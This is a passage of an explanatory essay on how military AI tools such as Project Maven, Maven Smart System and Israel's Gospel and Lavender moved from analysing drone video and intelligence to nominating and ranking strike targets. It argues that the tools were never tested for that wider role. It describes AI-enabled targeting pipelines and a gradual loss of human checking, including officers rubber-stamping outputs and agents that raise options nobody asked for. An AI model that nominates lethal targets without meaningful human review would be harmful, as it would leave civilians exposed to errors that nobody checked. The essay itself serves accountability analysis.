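# How military analysis tools become decision tools, and why their original tests stop applying

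## What separates an analysis tool from a decision tool?

Armed forces collect far more video, imagery and intercepted communications than their analysts can review, and over the past decade they have bought AI software to sort the material. Much of that software started out as an analysis tool, which helps a person understand a situation, for example by drawing a box around a vehicle in a video or summarising a radio call. A decision support system proposes, ranks or compares actions for a person to approve. Some systems have changed from analysis tools into decision support systems, the best known being Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme begun in 2017.

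A tool's move from analysis to decision matters mainly because of testing. Before a tool goes into service, somebody usually tests how well it does the job its buyers had in mind. A good result may be poor evidence of how well the tool will do a different job.

### From a video frame to a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the American guide to the steps between a sensor and a strike. In an invented example, a drone is filming a road at dusk when a flatbed truck carrying something long under a tarpaulin pulls up behind a warehouse.

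Software first detects an object by drawing a box around a patch of pixels that looks like one. It then identifies the object by attaching a label such as "truck", perhaps with a score for how well the picture fits. An analyst or another program may go further and write "rocket launcher", which adds a claim about what the truck is used for. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates a target's physical characteristics (what it is) from its functional ones (what it does). Sensors can pick up the physical characteristics, but function is usually impossible to observe directly, and working it out can take a good deal of speculation. A camera can establish that an object is a truck, but an analyst or a program has to infer whether it supplies a rocket battery or a building site.

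Up to this point, everyone has only been describing the road. Target nomination puts a specific person, object or place forward as a candidate for attack, which turns the label into a proposal to act, though the picture can stay the same. The nomination adds a claim about purpose, since for the U.S. Air Force something matters as a target only if it enables something the enemy does that the commander needs to affect.

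The line between analysis tools and decision tools is a little blurred in practice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the term "emerging target" for a detection, such as a truck, that meets enough criteria for staff to evaluate it as a potential target. Staff can then discard the truck, enter it on the no-strike list of protected things, keep watching it, or nominate it for further development. A program that only filters detections by those criteria is already close to nominating. American staffs also nominate twice. The first nomination opens a file on the truck and sends it for further examination. After the checks, a commander's staff makes the second nomination by picking the truck from a list of validated targets for attack within a set period, such as a single day's air operations. Software that makes the second nomination is much closer to the attack than software that makes the first.

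The checks come between the two nominations. Target vetting establishes whether the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate and current, for example whether an object is really a launcher or whether a truck was still there an hour ago. This check is optional in the 2018 text. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that have a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use as well as a military one, because vetting every target would overload the intelligence agencies. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' assessment.

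Target validation is a separate check of whether attacking a target would be lawful and fit the commander's orders. A truck that does carry rockets can fail validation because of where it is parked. A worse problem is that validation relies on the facts in the file, so a careful legal review may still approve a target when the file describes the wrong truck.

Next, specialists choose a weapon and estimate the damage it would do to the target and anything nearby. A commander approves, rejects or modifies the plan. If the commander approves, an aircraft or gun crew carries out the strike, and analysts then assess the damage. They also recommend whether to strike again, which can lead back to the earlier steps.

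This order is idealized. Staff might take a fixed warehouse through it over days or weeks, which doctrine calls deliberate targeting. A truck that may drive off in ten minutes calls for dynamic targeting, in which staff make the same decisions quickly and partly in parallel. If the machine that finds the truck can also hit it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for much shorter coordination and approval. Terms also vary between forces. NATO defines "target" more broadly than the United States, which has formally reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations.

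### One output, two roles

Analysis tools and decision support systems are often the same product, used differently. Suppose the truck software produces a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. An analyst uses the list as an analysis tool when she counts traffic on the road for a weekly report. On the next shift, an officer sorts the same list by score and works down from the top, considering whether to strike each truck. He is using it as a decision support system, even though no engineer has changed the code.

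Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, use "decision support system" more broadly, for any model-based platform that processes data to help decision-makers. They divide the military ones into intelligence processing and target nomination. The narrower meaning is more useful for following a tool as its role changes, but their comparison of the two groups supports the point about roles. They write that both kinds of system may make exactly the same mistakes with the same inaccuracy, and that only the significance of the output differs. A vehicle wrongly labeled a "rocket launcher" makes a statistic wrong in the weekly report, but the same error on the officer's list may get the driver killed.

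Their sorting shows how hard it is to classify tools by product. They place MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American software company Palantir, under intelligence processing, but add that its recommendations and alerts could make it a core contributor to strikes.

A tool's design helps determine whether it is a decision tool. Palantir built Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes demonstrations in which a computer-vision model puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user selects the target, compares the aircraft or other assets that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result, all in one interface. A screen that ranks ways of attacking a target is decision support, even if the manual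 calls it something else. But when the output is only a label or a score, the design doesn't settle whether the tool is for analysis or decisions, so one has to look at what people do with the output.

The word "validation" can also mislead, because it refers to two different checks. CSIS uses it for the human check on labels that Maven's AI produces, such as confirming that the yellow box contains a truck. Target validation covers whether anyone may lawfully attack the truck, which the person checking the label hasn't examined.

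Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about how a system performs under stated conditions and judging it against stated criteria. Intended use means the task, users, data and conditions for which a system's makers and buyers specified and tested it. For the truck software, the intended use might be labelling vehicles in daytime drone video of desert roads, with trained imagery analysts as the users, and the criterion for passing might be that it finds nine trucks out of ten. Even if it passes, nobody has yet measured how often "rocket launcher" is right at dusk, or whether an officer with two minutes to spare notices a bad box.

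Military planners already accept this kind of limit for weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that an estimate of a weapon's effectiveness applies to one force against one target under particular conditions, and that fairly minor variations can make it unreliable.

### Four kinds of scope growth

Scope growth is a neutral term meaning that a tool has come to do more, or people have come to rely on it for more, than its buyers bought and tested it for. There are four kinds, and any of them can occur without the others.

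The most visible kind of change is the addition of new functions. For example, software that draws boxes around trucks might be updated to also suggest which aircraft could reach them. The Maven programme began by labelling video, and Maven Smart System later added a ranking of strike assets.

People can also start checking a tool's output less, even though its function stays the same. Two analysts may confirm every "rocket launcher" label at first, then only one, and eventually someone just glances at a sample. This is easy to overlook because the software and its official purpose don't change. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), on Swedish surveillance law, treats it as a separate development and calls it a "safeguard rollback". Sweden's 2007 law on preventive surveillance required particular reasons to assume that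 a specific person would commit a serious crime. An evaluation found that standard hard to meet in practice, and in 2015 a looser test of "significant risk" replaced it, with a lower bar still for people tied to a suspect organisation. The law's aim stayed largely the same. Naarttijärvi thinks such changes draw less public attention than new powers do because they are technical. That seems right for military review procedures too, which outsiders rarely see.

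Third, the system may come to cover more people and places, or different ones. Sweden's first preventive measures, from the 1970s, covered foreigners whom the state wanted to deport but could not, usually no more than three a year. The 2007 law extended preventive surveillance well beyond that group. The equivalent for the truck software would be moving it from desert roads to a city where the same model of flatbed delivers bread. Adding users is also a change of this kind, because the intended use includes who uses the system. Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from Palantir's claimed growth rate that the figure has since reached roughly 80,000.

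Finally, the volume can rise, a change the Swedish categories do not include. This may look harmless because each item gets the same treatment as before, but reviewers have limited hours. Ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 4,800 minutes between them. That allows 48 minutes per nomination at 100 nominations a day, but less than five at 1,000, even though the review procedure is unchanged. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before it. This shows that volume can jump tenfold, but the figure counts strikes, not minutes of review, so it cannot show how closely anyone checked the targets.

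In the example, then, higher volume also means less checking. That will be common but isn't inevitable, since a force could hire more reviewers. Maven and Israel's reported targeting systems in Gaza mix the four kinds differently.

### "Mission creep" and "function creep"

This is usually called mission creep, a phrase from the American intervention in Somalia. US troops went there in December 1992 to protect famine relief. According to *Mission Creep* (2025), a Military.com article, President George H. W. Bush described the objective as limited, but within months the forces were hunting the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid under a broadened UN mandate. The phrase was in American newspapers by 1993. The earliest citation in *mission creep*, an entry in the online dictionary Word Spy, is a line from that year about how the operation had "unofficially widened its role".

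In Somalia, the case that gave mission creep its name, the change was partly official. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Pull Out of Somalia* noted at the time that the phase limited to famine relief ended on 26 March 1993, when the UN Security Council passed Resolution 814. Governments voted for that change of mandate in public. Whether the term fitted was disputed, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's history of the operation has a section on "The Debate over 'Mission Creep'".

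"Function creep" is the equivalent term in the study of databases and surveillance. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, gives the example of a system for controlling entry to company grounds that the employer later uses to track attendance. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on what it meant. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system. The important idea is that small steps can add up to a change of kind. The term is also an accusation, since "creep", as Koops points out, suggests slowness, invisibility and stealth.

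Those suggestions fit some cases badly, so a neutral term is preferable. The officer who began sorting trucks by score on a night shift had nobody's approval, and his superiors may not know he does it. But when Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote in March 2026 that Maven Smart System would become a program of record, a formally approved item in the Pentagon's budget, he was deliberately and officially expanding its role in the military. Kornweitz argues that creep is normal for algorithmic systems because their makers build them to be repurposed, and that treating each new use as an aberration therefore gives a false impression of control. This is a persuasive description of a platform like Maven, but the original purpose still matters because testers evaluated the system for that purpose.

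Approval is separate from testing. A senior official can approve a new use that no one has tested, and the officer's sorted list might prove to work well if someone measured its performance.

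## How did Project Maven grow from labelling video to planning strikes?

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo titled *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. The memo gave the team the broad objective of turning the Pentagon's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". Its narrower first task was to help analysts get through drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS), using software that would detect and classify objects and send alerts. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using the platform that grew out of this work, and it could rank the aircraft and other assets available to strike a target.

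### Drone video, 2017

The Pentagon had far more video than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone's sensors collected. Much of their work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow, data-heavy problem in which lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous, and counting cars seemed to meet those criteria.

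Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran the project from its start until late 2021. Before Work signed the memo, one of Cukor's colleagues had paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever one particular kind of object came into view, and that was enough to impress Work, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

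In public, officials presented the project as help for overworked analysts. Breaking Defense (2017), a trade news site, said this was not an AI "with its finger on the launch button". Cukor told a conference that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He added that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). But in the same talk he also connected the project to weapons, saying that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

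By December the team had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand and given its first algorithms to analysts working on real missions. Allen reported strong praise from users that month. In an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*), Manson gives a much less flattering account of the early deployment in Somalia. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so a label flickered on and off as the model detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also detected everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

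They tried again after someone who understood their work joined and helped adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark an object with a box or a blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on a person's shoulder. Then, during a live raid, the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the screeners had seen. Allen and Manson may be describing different places, but Manson's account is probably the better guide to how well the software worked, because she has had years of hindsight and hundreds of interviews, while Allen was writing within weeks of the first deployment.

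The raid also shows that labelling was already close to action. The software was officially meant to help intelligence analysts, but in Somalia its labels were reaching people in the middle of an operation.

### A map with targets on it, 2018 to 2020

In 2018, Maven's use grew to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and its algorithms began to process text, photographs, security-camera feeds and footage from blimps. Work's memo had authorised this kind of growth in advance, but only within intelligence. It directed the team, once it had succeeded with drone video, to carry similar technology into "other defense intelligence mission areas".

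A new display mattered more than the new data. Early users saw Maven's detections inside whatever program they already used to watch drone footage. Cukor wanted a dedicated program with coordinates on a digital map, which Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war". He first hoped Google would build it. When Google declined to renew its contract after employee protests, he turned to Palantir, which at first did not want to make the user interface without also doing the data analysis. Over about six months, Palantir developed a pilot in competition with other organisations, and the pilot became Maven Smart System.

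The display mattered because it changed how people could use a detection. In a video viewer, a box around the truck from the earlier example marks part of a picture. On a map that also shows coordinates, reports from other sensors and the positions of friendly forces, the same box marks a place that somebody could shoot at, even if the detection model hasn't changed. Maven's users would get a ready-made decision tool, whereas the officer who sorted trucks by score had to improvise one.

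The map made sense even as a pure intelligence tool. In an interview that CSIS quotes, Cukor said that before such software his people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Putting everything on one screen was an obvious way to fix that, even for someone with no strikes in mind.

### Scarlet Dragon

In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to test how the platform could help with targeting. According to the Department of War, the series began as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters.

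*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains how Maven moved into planning strikes. The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with the project. Cukor was more interested in connecting intelligence to operations, and he found allies in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI for artillery, and General Erik Kurilla, a commander of the corps. Their soldiers used the exercises to rehearse whole strikes. They looked for potential targets, identified and located them, filtered out the unlawful ones, ranked the rest, assigned them to firing units and fired. Early exercises were simulated, and later ones used live ammunition against practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles that matched the exercise calendar.

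Maven's role changed most clearly at this point. Work's memo had not mentioned artillery. Probasco reports that redirecting the team's money and technology towards the corps's guns disrupted the intelligence community's own plans for the funding and caused friction between the two communities. Some soldiers also doubted the product, including one whose language CSET censored.

The study's best-known finding compares the corps with the time-critical targeting cell that the United States ran during the Iraq war, which many people regard as the most efficient in American military history. That cell had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco writes that the corps, using Maven Smart System, matched its performance with roughly 20.

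The comparison is decent evidence that the software saves a great deal of labour, but fairly soft evidence for a hundredfold saving in staff. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors who had worked on the system, and watched one development exercise. They were studying how an organisation had managed to build such software rather than how well it performed, and most of the people they interviewed had reason to be proud of it. The comparison includes no definition of performance, which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else. It also compares results from an exercise with results from a war. It doesn't measure how often the 20 people picked the right target, which is harder to learn on a practice range because the targets there are set out to be hit.

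Army leaders hoped to go much further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and the ones they dismissed. If a cell of 20 people did this alone, they would have 1,200 working minutes between them each hour, so each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention, with no time left for other work.

At this stage, some testing continued as the tool moved into its new role, so the corps was not relying only on old results from the drone-video work. The programme hired a company, MORSE, to test and evaluate the software continuously throughout development. Soldiers also noticed when changing weather made an algorithm worse, and operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell.

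### Ukraine and the spread to other commands

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and by May, the 18th Airborne Corps was using Maven to help Ukrainian forces find targets. Kraus reports that the corps sent packages that often gave the elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location for each potential target. It sent 70 of them on some days and 267 on the busiest. The Americans called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was itself fighting Russia. The term also obscures the fact that passing along such locations is target nomination, even when another army fires.

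The Pentagon was splitting up the project in the same year. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported in October that Congress was holding up the handover. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the government, took the computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), a newer Pentagon office, paid for licences for the Maven Smart System, where operators acted on the models' detections, and managed the system's text functions. This split makes it easy for each agency to test its own part and for neither to test the two together, though no public document shows whether that happened.

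When Kurilla moved from the 18th Airborne Corps to Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, he brought elements of Maven with him, according to C4ISRNet, a defence technology publication. By 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract in May 2024 opened the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as space. NATO bought its own version in the spring of 2025. That year the Pentagon also raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion, citing "growing demand".

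### What Maven Smart System does now

The basic sequence is still the one shown in the demonstrations. It starts with a yellow box around a possible target and ends with an order to strike it, all on one screen. In between, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in March 2026 that the same work had previously involved eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

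That manual handling was slow, and nobody would design a process that way, but it meant a person dealt with each detection several times before it led to a strike. This gave people some chance to notice a wrong detection, though how often they did is unknown.

Palantir later added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, through a layer of its software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. The first was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, which Palantir brought to classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. Claude later became the subject of a contract dispute with the Pentagon. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe several tools. Maven Threads lets users upload documents for the model to analyse. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information. Maven Logic lets people build, test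 and release, without writing code, functions that run on a language model.

Maven Logic is the most relevant of these to the question of scope. Adding a function used to require a developer and usually a contract, so somebody might at least have asked about testing along the way. If a staff officer can build a function in an afternoon, nobody may ask unless the command has its own rule about testing.

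Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that the language models help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and work out possible courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models. A vision model might label a truck outside the warehouse. A language model could add that similar trucks have stopped there on four nights, suggest that the warehouse supplies a rocket battery, and list possible responses. American doctrine treats such claims about function as the hard and speculative part of targeting. In 2017, Maven's designers needed to test whether software could find 38 classes of objects, and those tests would not show whether such claims were correct.

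An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold. CSIS repeats the figures without giving a method for either, so they are best read as one official's impression.

It is also hard to know how much of this staffs use. In a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action, but the scenario was imaginary and the features were still planned. Stronger evidence, if accurate, comes from the war with Iran. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Maven Smart System and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets to American forces, with precise locations.

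### The war with Iran

More than 1,000 targets were struck with the system's help on the first day of the war. The pace then fell but stayed high. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Pentagon officials credit Maven with a large share of this. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), testimony for a House subcommittee in May, Stanley wrote that the platform and a companion data system had enabled the strikes and compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the statement, he wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. He may mean two different steps, but he defines neither. Manson, who has separately reported that Central Command used Maven Smart System in the campaign, was more careful and told Hendrix that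 the thousand strikes on the first day were not necessarily because of AI. The United States had many aircraft and missiles in the region, and a force with a prepared target list can hit many targets quickly without new software.

No official has said how many of the 13,000 targets the software proposed, rather than displayed after people had found them. That number would be the most informative one about Maven's role. The public totals also don't include an error rate.

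Feinberg's memo of 9 March, written when the war was already under way, made the platform a program of record. He called for "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the cornerstone of the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces' sensors and weapons, a much broader aim than easing the strain on people who watch video. The memo put the CDAO in sole charge, ending the split of 2022, and moved the contracts to the Army. Bloomberg (2026) reports that Feinberg also justified formal status as a way to enable rigorous testing and evaluation standards and create clear lines of accountability.

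Awkwardly for the Pentagon, commanders were using Maven to fight a war before formal testing standards were in place. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) notes that every combatant command already had the system. Feinberg was still offering better testing standards as a future benefit. The corps's exercises show that the software had been through some testing by then.

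### Agents, accounts and budgets

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf). The main contractors include Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, according to Defense One (2026). The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds.

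In demonstrations of the earlier platform, Maven Smart System, a person starts the process by choosing a target on the screen. Agent Network can start the process itself, so a commander may receive options for dealing with something no one on the staff had asked about.

According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". In 2017, Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets at all for the time being. The statements are compatible because his promise was temporary, but the word "autonomously" allows for software that proposes a target and waits for approval. The department also promised rigorous testing throughout development and fielding. The announcement describes what the agents are for but includes no test results.

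The number of users grew quickly over the same months, though the exact rate is uncertain. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that about 50,000 people had used Maven in January and that more than 100,000 were now using it. Stanley testified in May that it had "over 50 thousand" users and claimed a fourfold increase, but gave no start date. A fourfold rise to 50,000 would have started from 12,500, fewer than the 20,000 users Maven reportedly had a year earlier.

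It is also unclear what a "user" is. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 1 October the Marine Corps began offering accounts to authorised personnel at every level of its organisation. A supply clerk with an account counts as a user just as an officer who picks targets does. Stanley told Congress that the question was no longer whether the system works but how to scale it to more than three million users.

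Many of the new users will not work on targeting. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon has extended Maven to logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting data, partly because the war showed how poorly the department could track its own munitions stocks. Croxton (2026) adds in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data.

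Tests of a targeting tool are poor evidence about its budget forecasts, for the same reason that tests of a labelling tool are poor evidence about its nominations. Errors in budget or inventory data could also affect strikes, even though they don't kill anyone directly. If the software ranks strike options partly by which munitions are available, a mistake in the inventory could change which weapon it ranks first.

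Maven continued to expand in November, when Poland signed a contract for Maven Smart System (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Feinberg had promised clear lines of accountability in his memo eight months earlier, but in November Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who was directing the programme (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). By then the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office, and its website no longer listed anyone below the top two posts.

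### Was targeting the aim from the start?

Manson's reporting suggests that the people behind Maven always meant it for strikes. If so, "mission creep" is the wrong name for what happened, and the public account of 2017 was at best incomplete. Manson told Hendrix that much of Cukor's struggle was to "go around intelligence and deliver AI straight to operations". The Pentagon did not make public that the early team was also trying to put AI on drones, and perhaps on missiles. She told The Verge that when she asked one person whether offensive strikes were meant to be part of the project, he answered "yeah, of course", and said that the goal of the intelligence was to take out high-value targets.

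Recollections like these deserve some suspicion, because the founders were speaking after the project had become famous, when it was flattering to claim foresight. Kraus, who admires the book, wonders whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view. But better evidence predates the project's success. Probasco found that Cukor had written two draft concepts on linking intelligence and operations before he arrived at the Pentagon, and his remark about weapon systems dates from 2017.

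Cukor may have known where he wanted to take the project, but the institution paying him had agreed to something narrower. Work's memo confined the project to defence intelligence. The Army gave it to an intelligence brigade, and intelligence officials had their own plans for the money. Probasco describes the move to artillery as a change of direction and praises the flexible contracts that made it possible.

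The man running the project and some people around him probably aimed from very early on to support strikes, although the department's declared aim was to sort video. No comparable evidence suggests that anyone in 2017 was planning for budgets or supply chains. Those uses seem to have been added opportunistically because the product was popular.

"Creep" therefore describes Maven poorly from the inside, since colonels and deputy secretaries made the large changes on purpose and were often proud of them. The word fits better from the outside, because the project's budget is classified and, since shortly after the Google protests in 2018, the project has been exempt from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Koops's definition of function creep requires a change that people do not perceive as it happens, so whether Maven meets it depends on which people are meant. Still,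 an attentive outsider could have seen some of it coming. Allen warned in December 2017 that the same drone video in which AI was counting cars could also help determine whether a person was taking part in hostilities and was open to attack.

Even if Cukor privately had strikes in mind while his team was testing whether software could find objects in video, those tests did not show whether it could help plan strikes.

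### The four kinds of growth

Readers can check each stage for all four kinds of scope growth. The table omits the 2022 split and the 2026 memo because they changed who ran Maven but not what it did.

| Stage | New functions | Less checking | New people or places | Higher volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020: more data, Palantir display | Text and photo analysis; a shared map | No public evidence | More than 60 sites | Likely |
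| From 2020: Scarlet Dragon | Support for each step of a strike | Unclear, though with far fewer staff | Artillery units | Goal of 1,000 decisions an hour |
| 2022: Ukraine | Locations for an ally to strike | No public evidence | A new war, climate and enemy | Up to 267 points in a day |
| 2024 to 2025: combatant commands | Language models | No public evidence | Five commands, then NATO | Likely |
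| Early 2026: Iran | Suggested targets, reportedly | Unknown | A new enemy and country | 13,000 targets in 38 days |
| June 2026: Agent Network | Options that nobody requested | Unknown | Three partner commands | Likely, by design |
| Autumn 2026 | Logistics and budgeting | Unknown | More than 100,000 users | More users, but no public count of outputs |

Most stages involved several kinds of change at once, and new functions usually arrived together with new users, so it is hard to say afterwards which change caused a problem. Ukraine comes closest to a case where only the surroundings changed, because the corps was doing roughly what it had rehearsed at home.

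The column on checking is nearly empty because the Pentagon publishes almost nothing about it, so the blanks should not reassure anyone. CSIS says the platform speeds up decisions without losing analytical rigour, but offers no measurements. The little evidence available suggests otherwise. One officer in Manson's book describes agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Tom's Hardware quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who took over the NGA in 2022, on a plan for Maven to begin sending commanders some intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated" by June 2026. If that plan went ahead, an officer deciding on a strike could be the first person to look at the intelligence behind it.

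## What is known about the growth of Israel's targeting systems in Gaza?

Israel's programme began with a shortage of targets, so its tools were close to targeting from the start. Project Maven, by contrast, began because the Pentagon had more video than its analysts could watch. Named officials, contracts and testimony to Congress document much of Maven's growth, but the fullest account of the Israeli tools comes from anonymous intelligence officers, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of it.

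### Running out of targets

In earlier wars the Israeli Air Force used up its known targets within a few weeks, according to an early commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. In 2019 the government announced a targeting directorate, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to build a "bank" of targets before the next war.

Filling the target bank by hand was slow. In *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a *Washington Post* investigation that the NZ Herald also ran, Dwoskin (2024) reports that analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve the target. In American terms, every target went through both vetting and validation. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza this way, while the new software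 produced 100 a day.

Yossi Sariel argued for using AI to generate targets in his book *The Human-Machine Team*, published in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." He had taken command of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, that February. He complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and wrote that AI could let armies create tens of thousands of targets while people still made the decision to attack.

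Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. About 48 hours into the war that followed, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes this exchange from the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

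The rate was about 750 targets a day at first and averaged 430 a day over five weeks, compared with fewer than 150 a day in 2014. The fast start probably owed a lot to the existing target bank. It is harder to explain how the army sustained three times the 2014 rate without some quicker way of finding targets.

### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests places to attack. Hundreds of predictive algorithms work through a shared store of intelligence called "the pool", which includes intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media. Dwoskin gives the example of an image-recognition algorithm that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. The system produces coordinates for a suspected tunnel, rocket or other target. An analyst vets the suggestion and, if the analyst approves it, a senior officer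 adds it to the target bank. A former military leader said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

The IDF (2024) describes the same arrangement in milder terms in a public explanation last updated in October 2026. It says it first used the Gospel operationally in 2021. According to the IDF, the tool suggests physical objects for an analyst to research because they are more likely to have a military link, the analyst examines the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised officer has to approve the result.

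As described, the tool produces something like the American "emerging target", a detection that deserves a closer look. If the analyst barely examines it, it is in effect a target nomination.

In the autumn of 2023 the target bank ran low, and two people familiar with the operation told Dwoskin that the army turned to the Gospel to generate hundreds more targets quickly. On 2 November the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. The word "helped" leaves the software's role unclear. At the rate Kohavi had claimed, 100 a day, it would have produced only about 2,700 new targets by that date. Either it was running much faster than that, or the 12,000 included many targets that people had found earlier.

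The kinds of target matter as much as the number. Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, lists tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks with the stated goal of shocking civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Commanders, not an algorithm, chose that broad category, and software that finds buildings quickly then produces a very long list of targets within it. A former intelligence officer called the result a "mass assassination factory" in the November 2023 investigation that brought the Gospel to wide attention, which Longreads (2023) excerpted.

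Senior commanders often could not tell which targets came from the software. Dwoskin reports that analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but that the daily reports to commanders did not separate the software's findings from those of human analysts. A former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew the difference.

### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, is based on interviews with six intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said the Lavender software uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to score almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Sariel's book gives examples of what could raise a person's score in a system like this, such as sharing a WhatsApp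 group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

Human Rights Watch inferred from a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 that Lavender probably uses positive unlabelled learning. Developers give the program data about people whom the military already considers militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The program looks for characteristics that these people share, then scores the rest of the population by resemblance to them. The unlabelled people include civilians and possibly undiscovered militants, so the program has no confirmed examples of civilians. Human Rights Watch notes that the tool in the lecture may be Lavender or another one built on the same technology.

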